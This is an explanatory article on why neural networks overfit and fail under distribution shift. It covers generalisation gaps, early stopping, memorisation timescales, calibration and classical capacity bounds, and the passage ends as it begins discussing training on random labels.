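# Why neural networks overfit their training data and fail on new distributions

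## Training error, held-out error and error on a new distribution

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It takes an input, such as an X-ray image, and returns an output, such as the probability of pneumonia. A training procedure sets the numbers using examples that already have the right answers attached. The trained network usually makes more mistakes on new examples from the same source than on its training examples, and it often makes even more on examples from a different source. Overfitting can contribute to the first increase. Distribution shift, a difference between the data a network trains on and the data it later has to handle, causes the second. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discusses distribution shift.

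### How training sets the numbers

A network's adjustable numbers are called its parameters, or weights. Each setting of the weights determines one classifier, which is a function from inputs to labels, and learning means finding a good setting (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026, *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*).

A loss function compares the network's output on one example with the right answer and returns a number that is larger when the output is worse. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and its average is the error rate. Training needs a smoother loss, because a tiny change to one parameter usually changes none of the predicted labels, so the error rate stays the same. For classification, the usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer.

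Stochastic gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. The procedure takes a random handful of training examples, runs them through the network and averages their losses. Next it computes the gradient, which gives for every parameter the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. It moves all the parameters a short distance the opposite way:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla_w \, \text{loss}$$

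Here $w$ stands for the parameters and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The next step uses another handful of training examples. One full pass through the training examples is an epoch, and training often runs for many epochs, so each example contributes to many updates of the parameters.

### Training error and expected error

Suppose hospital A supplies $n$ labelled X-rays. Write $S$ for this sample, $f$ for the finished network and $\ell$ for the loss. The training error (statisticians also say empirical risk) is the average loss on the sample:

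$$\hat{R}_S(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

The expected error, or true risk, is the average over the whole distribution $P$ behind the sample, meaning every case that hospital A could produce, each weighted by how often it turns up:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

We can't calculate this second number because we don't know $P$. We can relate it to measurable error by assuming that all the examples are independent draws from the same distribution. The independence assumption needs some care in practice. For example, two images of one patient's mouth are not independent draws, so *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026) keeps all of a patient's images on the same side of every split.

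If the examples are independent, a held-out set can be used to estimate the network's error on new X-rays from the same distribution. The hospital keeps some of its X-rays out of training and computes the average loss on those. The *Generalization* chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning explains that this estimate is fair because the network is already fixed when it is tested on the held-out examples, so estimating its error is ordinary estimation of a mean. The training error is not a fair estimate, because the parameters were chosen to make the loss on the training examples low. The chapter compares a student who memorises the answers to old exam papers with one who learns the patterns in them. The first scores 100% on recycled questions and the second 90%, so new questions are needed to tell which of them knows the subject.

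Held-out error is an estimate of the expected error. If a network gets 6% of 1,000 held-out images wrong, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.06 \times 0.94 / 1000}$, or about 0.75 percentage points, so the expected error plausibly lies between 4.5% and 7.5%. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) warn in *Mathematics of Data Science* that treating the held-out error as the expected error can hide noise in the test set, repeated use of the same test data, and distribution shift.

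### The error in use as a sum

Now hospital B adopts the network. Its patients and habits differ, so its X-rays come from another distribution, $Q$. The error at hospital B splits into three parts:

$$R_Q(f) = \underbrace{\hat{R}_S(f)}_{\text{training error}} + \underbrace{R_P(f) - \hat{R}_S(f)}_{\text{generalisation gap}} + \underbrace{R_Q(f) - R_P(f)}_{\text{distribution gap}}$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation holds for any network and any pair of hospitals. It doesn't explain the error, but it is useful for separating the two gaps. For example, if a network has an error of 1% in training, 6% on held-out X-rays from hospital A and 20% at hospital B, the generalisation gap is 5 points, the distribution gap is 14, and 1 + 5 + 14 = 20. Someone who had measured only the 1% and the 20% would know that the error rose by 19 points, but not whether more X-rays from hospital A would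 help.

*Discrimination of ground‐glass nodular lung adenocarcinoma pathological subtypes via transfer learning* reports the same decline in a network that sorts lung nodules. The network's accuracy was 89% in training and 80% on internal validation, a generalisation gap of about 9 points. For outside data, the study compares AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The AUC was lower on the outside sets than on either internal set, and clearly lower on one outside set than on another.

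The distribution gap can also be negative, because the new distribution may have easier cases. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, reports an average fall of 6% from internal to external performance across the 77 studies where the two could be compared, with results ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% loss. One eye-cancer model in *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* had an AUC of 0.864 internally and 0.931 at another clinic, possibly because the disease progressed at different rates in the two groups of patients.

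The literature uses these terms inconsistently. In learning theory, the "generalization gap" is the 5-point difference between training and held-out error. *Diagnostic Performance of Universal-Learning Ultrasound AI Across Multiple Organs and Tasks* (2025) uses the phrase for the change from internal to external data, which corresponds to the 14 points here. *Learning under Distribution Mismatch and Model Misspecification* (2021) defines it as the difference between error on the training sample and error on a different test distribution, which is 19 points here. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that the gap is also called "generalization error", but *Dive into Deep Learning* uses that name for the expected error itself, here 6%.

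*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) similarly splits the difference between a model's scores on an old test set and a new one into a distribution gap, an "adaptivity gap" caused by researchers tuning their models against the old test set, and sampling noise in the new one. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) used this kind of split on rebuilt versions of two image benchmarks, where accuracy had dropped. If tuning had caused the drop, later models, which had been tuned more, should have lost much of their lead over earlier models on the new images. Their lead grew instead, and the paper attributes the drop mainly to a distribution gap.

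### What overfitting is, and four things it is not

A network overfits when it fits accidents of the training sample in a way that raises its expected error. Suppose that, by chance, every patient with a pacemaker in hospital A's sample had healthy lungs. Treating a pacemaker as a sign of healthy lungs will lower the network's training error but raise its expected error.

*On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) says that a model fits the sample too closely when its true risk is higher than that of another model with a *higher* training error. The other model can be the same network earlier in training. Suppose the network from hospital A has a training error of 3% and an expected error of 5% after 10 epochs, and 1% and 6% after 40 epochs. The extra epochs lowered the training error by 2 points but raised the expected error by 1 point. Textbooks illustrate this with a plot in which the training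 loss is still falling after the held-out loss has begun to climb.

Overfitting made the network in this example 1 point worse, while its generalisation gap is 5 points. Many definitions nonetheless equate overfitting with the gap. IEEE's *Overfitting* does so explicitly, and *What is overfitting?* (2021) reports that the most readily agreed concept is based on a large difference between training error and either test error or the best achievable error, with the modeller deciding how much difference is acceptable. Valdenegro-Toro and Sabatelli (2022), who collected misconceptions from their own courses, concede in *Machine Learning Students Overfit to Overfitting* that the literature offers no clear threshold and that the diagnosis is a judgement call. Even with a clear threshold, the gap could not show whether a different network, or an earlier epoch, would have predicted better, because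 it only compares one network's error on two sets of data.

A perfect fit to the training data is not a reliable sign of overfitting either, though "a training loss of zero means it is overfitting" is the first student error listed by Valdenegro-Toro and Sabatelli. When the training error is zero, the generalisation gap equals the expected error, which may be 2% or 40%. Dive into Deep Learning explains that when a model is flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels, a low training error does not guarantee a low expected error or imply a high one. Networks that fit their training data perfectly and still predict well are common enough that researchers study them as a separate topic.

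Underfitting is easier to tell apart in principle, but people miss it because they look only at the gap between training and held-out error. A network with 18% error on its training images and 19% on held-out images has a gap of only 1 point, but it performs poorly. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that, in general, the gap does not show how good either error is in absolute terms. The class of models may be too restrictive to express the real pattern, in which case no amount of data will help. Bandeira and colleagues add two causes that a better training run could fix, which are too little training and too strong a penalty on large parameter values.

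Confusion about the term "overfitting" does the most harm when a network fails on a new distribution. Students train a network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, then draw their own digits in a painting program and find that the network misreads them. Valdenegro-Toro and Sabatelli call this "not exactly an overfitting problem", because the new images lie far from the training distribution. Yet the same paper recommends testing on images from the internet to show that any model can overfit, depending on the test data. These two positions conflict, and the first is correct. A textbook section titled *Overfitting* also mixes the two problems when it defines the term by regularities that do not appear in the test examples "or in the world from which the data ...".

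In principle, a second sample from hospital A would separate the two. The pacemaker pattern was a coincidence in the first sample, so it would not appear in the second. But if hospital A sends its sickest patients to one particular X-ray machine, that pattern would appear in the second sample too, and a network that relies on it would predict correctly for hospital A. It would fail only at hospitals that use their machines differently.

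### Two cases

In the first case, a network has an error of 6% on its training images, 6% on held-out images from hospital A and 20% on images from hospital B. Its generalisation gap is zero, so a developer who looks for overfitting in the results from hospital A will find none. The entire 14-point increase in error at hospital B is distribution gap.

*Efficacy of a comprehensive binary classification model* comes close to a real instance. Its network flags significant lesions in pictures from a swallowed camera capsule, and it was right on 97.9% of 80,000 internal test images but on only 85.5% of about 257,000 external ones. An internal error of 2.1% caps the generalisation gap at 2.1 points, since the training error cannot fall below zero. So the generalisation gap can account for at most 2.1 points of the 14.5% external error, and the distribution gap is about 12.5 points. (The cap assumes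 that the internal test pictures were independent of the training pictures. If frames from one patient sat in both sets, the internal score would flatter the network and the cap would be too low.)

For the second case, suppose three networks train on the same X-rays from hospital A. The first has 0% training error and 4% held-out error, the second 3% and 6%, and the third 9% and 9%, so their generalisation gaps are 4, 3 and 0 points. Choosing the smallest gap would select the third network, which has the highest held-out error. The first network has the largest gap, but it is the one to use at hospital A because its held-out error is lowest. These figures don't show that it overfits, because neither of the other networks predicts better. Dive into Deep Learning notes that the best predictive models in deep learning often perform far better on training data than on held-out data, and that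 the gap matters only to the extent that it prevents a lower expected error.

A small gap between held-out error and error on a new distribution can also be misleading. In the ultrasound challenge, the entry with the best internal AUC on a breast-cancer task fell from 0.612 to 0.474 on patients from an unseen institution. The overall winner's AUC fell less than half as much, to 0.508. Both scores on the new patients are close to 0.5, the AUC of random guessing.

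### Why closing one gap need not close the other

The generalisation gap exists because training fits the parameters to one finite sample. As hospital A supplies more examples, coincidences among them affect the fit less, and for a fixed class of models of limited flexibility the gap shrinks towards zero. The formula for the distribution gap, $R_Q(f) - R_P(f)$, does not include $S$, and this gap would remain even if the network had trained on every X-ray hospital A could ever take. Dive into Deep Learning stresses that, without a further assumption about how $P$ and $Q$ are related, a good result on one implies nothing about the other.

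$P$ and $Q$ can also differ in ways other than their mix of patients. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) developed a model on data from four hospitals and tested it at a fifth, where a performance gap remained even after the patients were matched. Mortality at the fifth hospital was 2.7%, against 3.4% at the others, and weighting the patients to make them comparable raised the fifth hospital's figure only to 2.8%. The paper suggests, as a plausible explanation, that the same measurements go with a different risk of death there. If so, a model that predicted risk perfectly at the first four hospitals would still be wrong at the fifth.

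Both gaps depend on $f$, so a change in training may well change both, but a change in one doesn't guarantee a change in the other. If hospital A collects enough X-rays that the network's training error and expected error there are both 4%, and the distribution gap stays at 14 points, the network still gets 18% of diagnoses wrong at hospital B. If the developers instead train the network on pooled X-rays from both hospitals, it may have 6% error on new patients at each hospital but only 1% on the training images.

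## How training fits a network to its particular examples

Suppose 1,000 classifiers label X-rays by flipping coins, and a hospital tests all of them on the same 100 labelled images. Most score close to 50%, but with so many classifiers, the best one usually scores about 66% by chance. On new images it scores about 50% like the rest, so it has a generalisation gap of about 16 points even though nobody adjusted it. The whole gap comes from using the same score to pick the classifier and to judge it.

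This selection effect grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with the number of examples. The best of a million coin-flippers would score about 74% on the 100 images, while the best of 1,000 would score about 51.6% on 10,000 images. Even if one of the 1,000 classifiers were truly right 60% of the time, at least one of the coin-flippers would usually beat it by luck on 100 images, but practically never on 10,000.

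Training selects in the same way among far more candidates, since every setting of the weights is one. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss on the training examples, without scoring each candidate. Fitting a coincidence in those examples lowers the loss just as fitting a real pattern does. In hospital A's sample, pacemakers happened to go with healthy lungs, so they contribute to the gradient along with the real signs of pneumonia. But the network often learns coincidences and real patterns at different speeds, which explains much of what happens during training.

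### Why strong patterns come before noise

A linear model, which multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results, is simple enough to solve exactly. Its inputs vary more in some directions than in others, where a direction is a weighted combination of features, such as the overall brightness of an image. Along a given direction, the inputs have variance $v$, the model's weight is $w$, and the true weight is $w^*$. The model is trained on $n$ examples whose labels contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Because of this noise, the weight that best fits the examples, $\hat{w}$, differs from $w^*$ by a random amount with variance $\sigma^2/(nv)$.

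If the loss is half the average squared error, its gradient in this direction is $v(w - \hat{w})$. Gradient descent with small steps, starting from a weight of zero, then follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = v(\hat{w} - w), \qquad \text{so} \qquad w(t) = \hat{w}\,(1 - e^{-vt})$$

where $t$ is the learning rate times the number of steps. The weight approaches $\hat{w}$ quickly if $v$ is large and slowly if $v$ is small. In a direction where the inputs hardly vary, changing the weight hardly changes any prediction, so the gradient is small.

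Within a single direction, training fits the true weight and the noise at the same speed, because both are part of $\hat{w}$. Stopping early can separate them well only if the real pattern lies mostly in strong directions and weak directions contain mostly noise.

To see what this does to new predictions, take the variances in the sample to be the same as in the population. The excess held-out error is the expected squared error minus $\sigma^2$, the part that no model could avoid. Averaged over possible samples, it is a sum over directions:

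$$\text{excess}(t) = \sum_j \left[\, v_j (w_j^*)^2 e^{-2v_j t} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 - e^{-v_j t}\right)^2 \right]$$

The first term is the part of the real pattern that the model hasn't learned yet, which shrinks during training, and the second is the noise that the model has already fit, which grows.

Suppose there is one strong direction with $v = 1$ and a true weight of 1, and nine weak directions, each with $v = 0.01$ and a true weight of 0. Let the noise variance be 10 and the number of examples 100, so that $\sigma^2/n = 0.1$.

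| Time $t$ | Training error | Expected error | Excess held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 11.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.4 | 9.87 | 10.09 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 9.81 | 10.10 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 9.33 | 10.24 | 0.24 |
| 500 | 9.00 | 10.99 | 0.99 |

The training error falls throughout. The expected error also falls steeply while the model learns the strong direction, but it rises again as the model fits noise in the weak directions. At $t = 5$ the model has covered 99% of the distance to $\hat{w}$ in the strong direction but only 5% in the weak ones. By $t = 500$ it has covered 99% in all ten directions, and each weak direction adds almost as much error as the noise in the strong one. The fully trained model is hardly better than the untrained one, which always predicts zero.

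The run's learning curves are its training error and held-out error plotted against time. (The term is also used for plots of error against the number of examples.) Here the curves start together, and the generalisation gap between them grows throughout. It is already 0.29 at $t = 5$, when the expected error is close to its lowest.

Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, derive the learning rate for each direction in the same way but drop the assumption about the variances. In their model, the inputs vary equally in all directions in the population, and some directions are weak in the sample only by chance. New examples vary as much in those directions as in any other, so wrong weights there increase the error far more. If the nine weak directions above were weak only in the sample, their noise would eventually add about 90 to the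 expected error instead of 0.9. Such directions are most common when the number of parameters is close to the number of examples, which is also where Advani and Saxe find the worst late rise in error.

### Early stopping

In the example, anyone who stopped training at $t = 2.4$ would get a model with about a tenth of the excess error of the fully trained one. The formula gives the best stopping time for a single direction. Setting the derivative of its contribution to zero gives

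$$t^* = \frac{1}{v}\,\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{v\,(w^*)^2}{\sigma^2/n}\right)$$

The best stopping time is $\ln 11$, or about 2.4, for the strong direction and 0 for the weak ones, which contain nothing to learn. All directions train for the same length of time, so any single stopping time is a compromise. Here the compromise does almost no harm, because training finishes fitting the strong direction before it has made much progress along the weak ones.

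The compromise is much worse when a weak direction carries part of the real pattern. If one of the nine weak directions had a true weight of 10, it would matter as much to the predictions as the strong direction. Stopping at $t = 5$ would then leave an excess error of about 1.0, because the model would have learned hardly any of that weight. Even the best stopping time, about $t = 75$, would leave an excess error of 0.57. Early stopping therefore assumes that the useful information is in directions where the inputs vary a lot, and it fails to the extent that this is false. It also can't remove a strong pattern that holds only in the training distribution, which a network may learn early, as it does other strong patterns.

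More data lowers the error and also makes it best to stop training later. With ten times as many examples, $\sigma^2/n$ falls to 0.01, the best stopping time rises from 2.4 to a little over 4, and training forever would leave an excess error of only 0.1. Advani and Saxe find the same slow, roughly logarithmic growth in the best stopping time as the data get cleaner.

Early stopping has much the same effect as a penalty on large weights. Ridge regression adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights, which multiplies the fitted weight in each direction by $v/(v+\lambda)$. Stopping at time $t$ multiplies it by $1 - e^{-vt}$. Both factors are near 1 in strong directions, where $v$ is large, and near 0 in weak ones. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) proves that, with $\lambda = 1/t$, the error in the weights under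 early stopping is never more than 1.69 times the error under ridge regression. In an example by Advani and Saxe, early stopping performed within 3% of ridge regression with the best possible penalty, which no other method can beat under their assumptions about the noise and the true weights.

Developers don't know the true weights or the noise, so they use a held-out set to decide when to stop training. They measure the held-out loss every few epochs, save the weights each time, and keep the version with the lowest loss. Because the held-out loss fluctuates, they usually wait for several checks without improvement rather than stopping at the first rise. Choosing the lowest loss favors versions that did well partly by chance, so the chosen version's held-out score tends to be slightly too good. This bias is small with a few dozen similar candidates and thousands of held-out examples, and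 a separate test set avoids it.

Late overfitting of this kind also requires repeated examples, because gradient descent starts to fit the chance features of a sample when it reuses that sample. If every step uses new examples, each gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected error, and Advani and Saxe note that overtraining is then impossible.

### How far this carries over to real networks

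In a network with several layers, the weights in one layer change the effect of the weights in the next, so the network no longer learns each direction independently. Advani and Saxe first add layers without any nonlinearity. For networks with a single output and small starting weights, they show that depth changes the overall speed of learning, but the network still learns weaker directions later than stronger ones. Learning starts slowly, while all the weights are small.

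They then trained nonlinear networks with one hidden layer on about 300 noisy examples generated by another small network. Held-out error again rose late in training, and stopping early changed which network was best. A network with about 5 hidden neurons had the lowest held-out error after very long training, while one with 34,430 did well with early stopping. The same trends appeared on 1,024 handwritten 7s and 9s from MNIST, though less clearly, partly because those runs lasted only 5,000 epochs instead of tens of thousands.

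Small starting weights matter in all of these results. Stopping early keeps the weights near their starting values, which helps only if those values do little harm. A large random starting weight in a weak direction adds error that training takes a long time to remove.

More recent theory extends this ordering to nonlinear networks. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) studies wide networks as they learn a function defined by another network. With each of three activation functions, the networks learn the function's first- and second-order components before the higher-order ones. As in the linear case, simpler structure comes first. But the later components are strongly coupled, so unlike the ten directions above, they aren't each learned on a separate timescale.

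Overfitting can also come before useful learning. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) studies a task in which the label depends on the size of the input along one hidden direction but not on its sign, so a network can't find that direction from a simple correlation with the label. In some of its experiments, the first phase of training is pure overfitting, and the network finds the hidden direction only afterwards, an example of delayed generalisation. With 5 examples per input dimension, the network never found the direction. With 10, it took until about $t = 300$, and with 50, learning was rapid and the generalisation gap negligible. With 10 examples per dimension, the network overfit first even though the labels contained no noise, and stopping at the first sign of overfitting would have ended training before it learned anything useful.

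Networks tend to learn real patterns before they fit noise, but this depends on the task, the starting weights and the amount of data. The order is reliable when gradient descent can easily find the real pattern.

### Separate timescales for learning and overfitting

In the linear example, the variances $v = 1$ and $v = 0.01$ were chosen to separate learning from overfitting. Two papers from 2025 show a similar separation in larger models, where it arises without being designed.

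*Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) studies a network with $m$ hidden neurons. The labels depend on one hidden direction in the inputs, plus noise. The network's output is an average over the neurons, each multiplied by an output weight. These weights start at a moderate size that doesn't depend on $m$.

Training goes through three stages. First, the neurons align with the hidden direction in a time that doesn't depend on $m$, and training error and expected error fall together. Then the training error falls slowly for a long time while the generalisation gap stays small. Finally, once the training time is comparable to $m$, the gap grows as the training error goes to zero and the expected error rises.

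The delay comes from the output weights, which grow slowly. Until their typical size reaches about $\sqrt{m}$, the network can't fit random noise in the labels, however long the neurons adjust to the current output weights. Late in training, once the weights are that large, the network fits the noise, and the neurons also lose most of the alignment with the hidden direction that they had learned. Montanari and Urbani call this loss "feature unlearning".

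If the output weights start at about $\sqrt{m}$ instead, the network partly or entirely skips the stage in which it learns the hidden direction. *Theory of learning of high-dimensional controlled non-linear dynamical systems (I)* (2026) summarises the result with the same condition, that the two timescales appear only if the network starts with low enough complexity.

Montanari and Urbani also conclude that larger networks start to overfit later. But their comparison keeps $n/(md)$ fixed, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions, so a network with twice as many neurons also gets twice as many examples. Their result therefore doesn't show that a larger network would overfit later on the same data.

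Most of the analysis replaces the network's errors with a Gaussian approximation, which matched simulations of real two-layer networks well. The rigorous results show only that the gap stays small for times well below $m^{1/4}$, which rules out very early overfitting but doesn't establish that it begins at a time of order $m$. *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning* (2026) offers some further support by finding a similar split between fast and slow dynamics in networks trained by stochastic gradient descent.

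Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured the two times in diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They trained models on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. During training, they repeatedly generated 10,000 images and checked how realistic the images were and how many were copies. They counted an image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training photograph was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

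With 4 million parameters, the models produced good images after about 100,000 steps, regardless of the number of training photographs. They began copying those photographs after about 300 steps per photograph, or roughly 307,000 steps for 1,024 photographs. The results are consistent with this, since the model trained on 1,024 photographs produced no copies at 190,000 steps, but 47.2% of its images were copies at 1.62 million. By these estimates, a model trained on fewer than about 330 photographs would start copying before it produced good images. Above that number, each additional photograph lengthens the period in which a developer can stop training with good images and no copies.

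A model trained on more photographs sees each one less often in a given number of steps, but this alone doesn't explain why it takes longer to memorise them. Bonnaire and colleagues trained models on sets of 128 to 512 photographs, using every photograph in every step. At any given step, each model had then seen each of its photographs equally often, and the time to memorisation still grew in proportion to the number of photographs.

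Bonnaire and colleagues give an explanation close to the linear example. The function that would reproduce the training photographs exactly has a smooth part, which is nearly the same for any large sample of faces, and an irregular part, which depends on the particular photographs. Networks tend to learn smooth functions first. In a simplified model where only the last layer learns, Bonnaire and colleagues calculated the learning speeds and found two separate groups. The speeds for the general pattern don't depend on the number of examples, while those for the individual examples fall as that number grows.

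Doubling a model's width roughly halved both the time it took to produce good images and the time before it first copied training photographs. This result may look like the opposite of Montanari and Urbani's because Bonnaire and colleagues kept the number of photographs fixed while they varied the width, and because the two papers measure time differently.

The experiments with faces used small images, models of 1 to 16 million parameters and stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Most diffusion models use another optimiser, Adam, which Bonnaire and colleagues tried only on artificial data. With Adam, the two times also appeared and the second still grew in proportion to the number of examples, but both came after far fewer steps. The proportional growth therefore has broader support than the figure of 300 steps per photograph, which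 applies to the set-up used for faces.

In these runs, the held-out loss began to rise some time before the first copies appeared, so a rising held-out loss is a useful early warning of copying in image generators. It is harder to interpret in classifiers.

### When held-out loss rises but accuracy holds

A classifier's held-out loss can get worse while its accuracy stays the same. Cross-entropy loss depends on the probability that the network gives to the right answer, whereas accuracy depends only on which answer has the highest probability. Suppose the network misclassifies an image and gives the right answer a probability of 0.2. The loss on that image is $-\ln 0.2$, or 1.6. If further training lowers the probability to 0.001, the loss rises to 6.9, but the accuracy doesn't change because the image was already misclassified.

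A few confidently misclassified images can dominate the average loss. For example, a network might classify 94 of 100 held-out images correctly, assigning the right answer a probability of 0.9 on each, and misclassify the other 6, assigning the right answer a probability of 0.2. The average loss is then about 0.20. If those probabilities change to 0.99 and 0.001, the loss on the 94 correct images falls by nine tenths, but the average loss more than doubles, to about 0.42, while accuracy stays at 94%.

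Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues observed this in a network they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes (*Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, 2020). After epoch 150, the average held-out loss rose markedly, entirely because of misclassified images, while the loss on correctly classified ones kept falling. They attribute the rise to the cross-entropy loss, which reaches zero only when the network gives the right answer a probability of exactly 1. Even after the network has classified every training image correctly, gradient descent can still lower the training loss by enlarging the weights. Larger weights make the network more confident in general, including where it is wrong.

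Held-out accuracy can even improve while the held-out loss rises. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. Its held-out error rate fell from 29% to 27% as its held-out loss rose. Whether the network was overfitting in those epochs therefore depends on the measure used. It was overfitting by cross-entropy, since an earlier version had a higher training loss and a lower held-out loss, but not by the share of wrong labels, since the later version mislabeled fewer held-out examples.

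The choice of measure matters for early stopping because the epoch with the lowest held-out loss may not be the one with the highest accuracy. Mukhoti and colleagues tried stopping training when the network's confidence best matched its accuracy on held-out images. This also made its confidence more reliable on the test images, but the error rate was significantly higher. They found no stopping point that gave both the most reliable confidence and the lowest error rate.

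A developer who needs only the labels can follow the held-out error rate and ignore some rise in the loss, but the rise matters to someone who needs the probabilities, for instance to decide which X-rays a doctor should check. They can keep the more accurate network and correct its confidence after training. Guo and colleagues do this by dividing the scores from which the network computes its probabilities by a single number, fitted on held-out data. This changes the probabilities but not the ranking of the answers, so the accuracy stays the same. Methods that instead discourage overconfidence during training tend to lower accuracy, according to *h-calibration* (2025).

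## Capacity and the limits of the classical explanation

As in the coin-flipping example, a rich class of classifiers contains some that fit the sample by luck. Classical learning theory starts from this selection effect and calculates, for a given number of examples, a limit that the generalisation gaps of all classifiers in the class are likely to stay within. The limit is small if the class is small or the sample is large. The argument is sound, but for a typical neural network the limit is far above 100% error, and experiments since 2016 suggest that tighter calculations alone would not solve the problem.

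### The bound for a finite class

Take one classifier $h$ that someone chose before looking at the data. Each training example is then a fair test of it, and its training error is an average of $n$ independent results. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average is likely to fall below its expected value:

$$\Pr\left[R_P(h) - \hat{R}_S(h) \ge \epsilon\right] \le e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

Now let the class $H$ contain $|H|$ classifiers. The probability that at least one of them has a gap of $\epsilon$ or more is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, $|H|\,e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. Setting this sum equal to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $\epsilon$ gives the bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier in the class satisfies

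$$R_P(h) - \hat{R}_S(h) \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Because the inequality holds for all the classifiers at once, it holds for whichever one training selects. As the sample grows, training error approaches expected error across the whole class, a property called uniform convergence.

For 1,000 coin-flippers, 100 images and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 22 percentage points, and the best coin-flipper's actual gap is about 16. With 10,000 images, the bound is 2.2 points and the actual gap is about 1.6. The bound is somewhat loose here but informative. It depends on the logarithm of the number of classifiers, so squaring that number raises the bound by at most 41%. Quadrupling the number of examples halves it.

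Uniform convergence also justifies choosing the classifier with the lowest training error. If every classifier's training error is within $\epsilon$ of its expected error, the chosen classifier's expected error is at most $\epsilon$ above its training error, and the training error of the best classifier in the class is at most $\epsilon$ above its expected error. Since the chosen classifier has the lowest training error, its expected error is at most $2\epsilon$ higher than the best classifier's.

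### VC dimension

Most classes are infinite, because their parameters are real numbers. A straight line that separates two kinds of points in a plane can have infinitely many positions, but most small movements of the line change no labels on a given sample. The capacity of a class therefore depends on how many different labellings it can produce on a sample.

A class of classifiers shatters a set of points if it contains a classifier for every possible labelling of them. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it can shatter. Straight lines can produce all eight labellings of the corners of a triangle, but they can't shatter any set of four points. For example, no line separates one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other. The VC dimension of lines in a plane is therefore 3, and that of linear classifiers with $d$ features is at most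 $d+1$.

Lafon and Thomas (2021), in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, give a version of the bound in terms of the VC dimension $V$. For any distribution, the largest difference between training error and expected error in the class is, on average over samples, at most

$$4\sqrt{\frac{V \ln(n+1)}{n}}$$

With ten features and a million examples, this comes to about 5 points.

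In binary classification, uniform convergence holds on every distribution if and only if the VC dimension is finite. The number of parameters is a poor proxy for VC dimension. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the sine curves $\sin(\alpha x)$, which have one parameter but an infinite VC dimension, because a high enough frequency can produce any labelling of suitably placed points.

### Bias and variance

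A small class has a small gap but may contain no good classifier. The textbook account therefore describes a trade-off, which takes an exact form for squared error. Imagine training the same kind of model on many different samples $S$ from one distribution, and write $f_S$ for the result and $f^*$ for the true function. At a given input $x$, the expected squared error is

$$\underbrace{\left(f^*(x) - \mathbb{E}_S f_S(x)\right)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_S\, f_S(x)}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}}$$

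Bias is the error of the average prediction. Variance measures how much the prediction changes from one training sample to another. The formula for early stopping in the previous section was the sum of squared bias, which came from the part of the pattern the model had not yet learned, and variance, which came from the noise it had fit.

In the textbook picture, a larger model class lowers the bias and raises the variance, so the expected error is U-shaped, with its minimum at an intermediate capacity. Models below that capacity underfit and models above it overfit. Interpolation, or fitting every training example exactly, would then be a warning sign of overfitting. But a plot of held-out error can't confirm this explanation. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* points out that the total error and the bias can both fall while the variance is still rising, so testing the trade-off requires measuring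 bias and variance separately.

### The bound for a neural network

A network with a million 32-bit parameters has at most $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ different settings. The natural logarithm of that number is about 22.2 million. With 50,000 training examples, the bound for a finite class is

$$\sqrt{\frac{22{,}200{,}000}{2 \times 50{,}000}} \approx 15$$

The term for $\delta$ is too small to matter. An error rate can't exceed 1, so a bound of 15 on the gap would hold for any network. The bound would drop below 1 only with more than 11 million examples, and reach 5 percentage points only with about 4.4 billion.

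The VC bound is also uninformative. If a class can shatter the training set, its VC dimension is at least $n$, and the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible error rate, for every sample size.

This doesn't yet refute the classical explanation, because both calculations count every network that the architecture can express. Gradient descent may reach only a small part of that class. If so, the effective capacity would be low, and a much tighter bound might apply to the networks that training produces.

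### Training on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether training can reach only simple functions. They replaced each training label in standard image data with a random one, then trained standard networks with the same settings as for the original labels. The random labels had no connection with the images, but they stayed the same throughout training, so a network could memorise them. If training could reach only simple functions, the training error should have stayed high.

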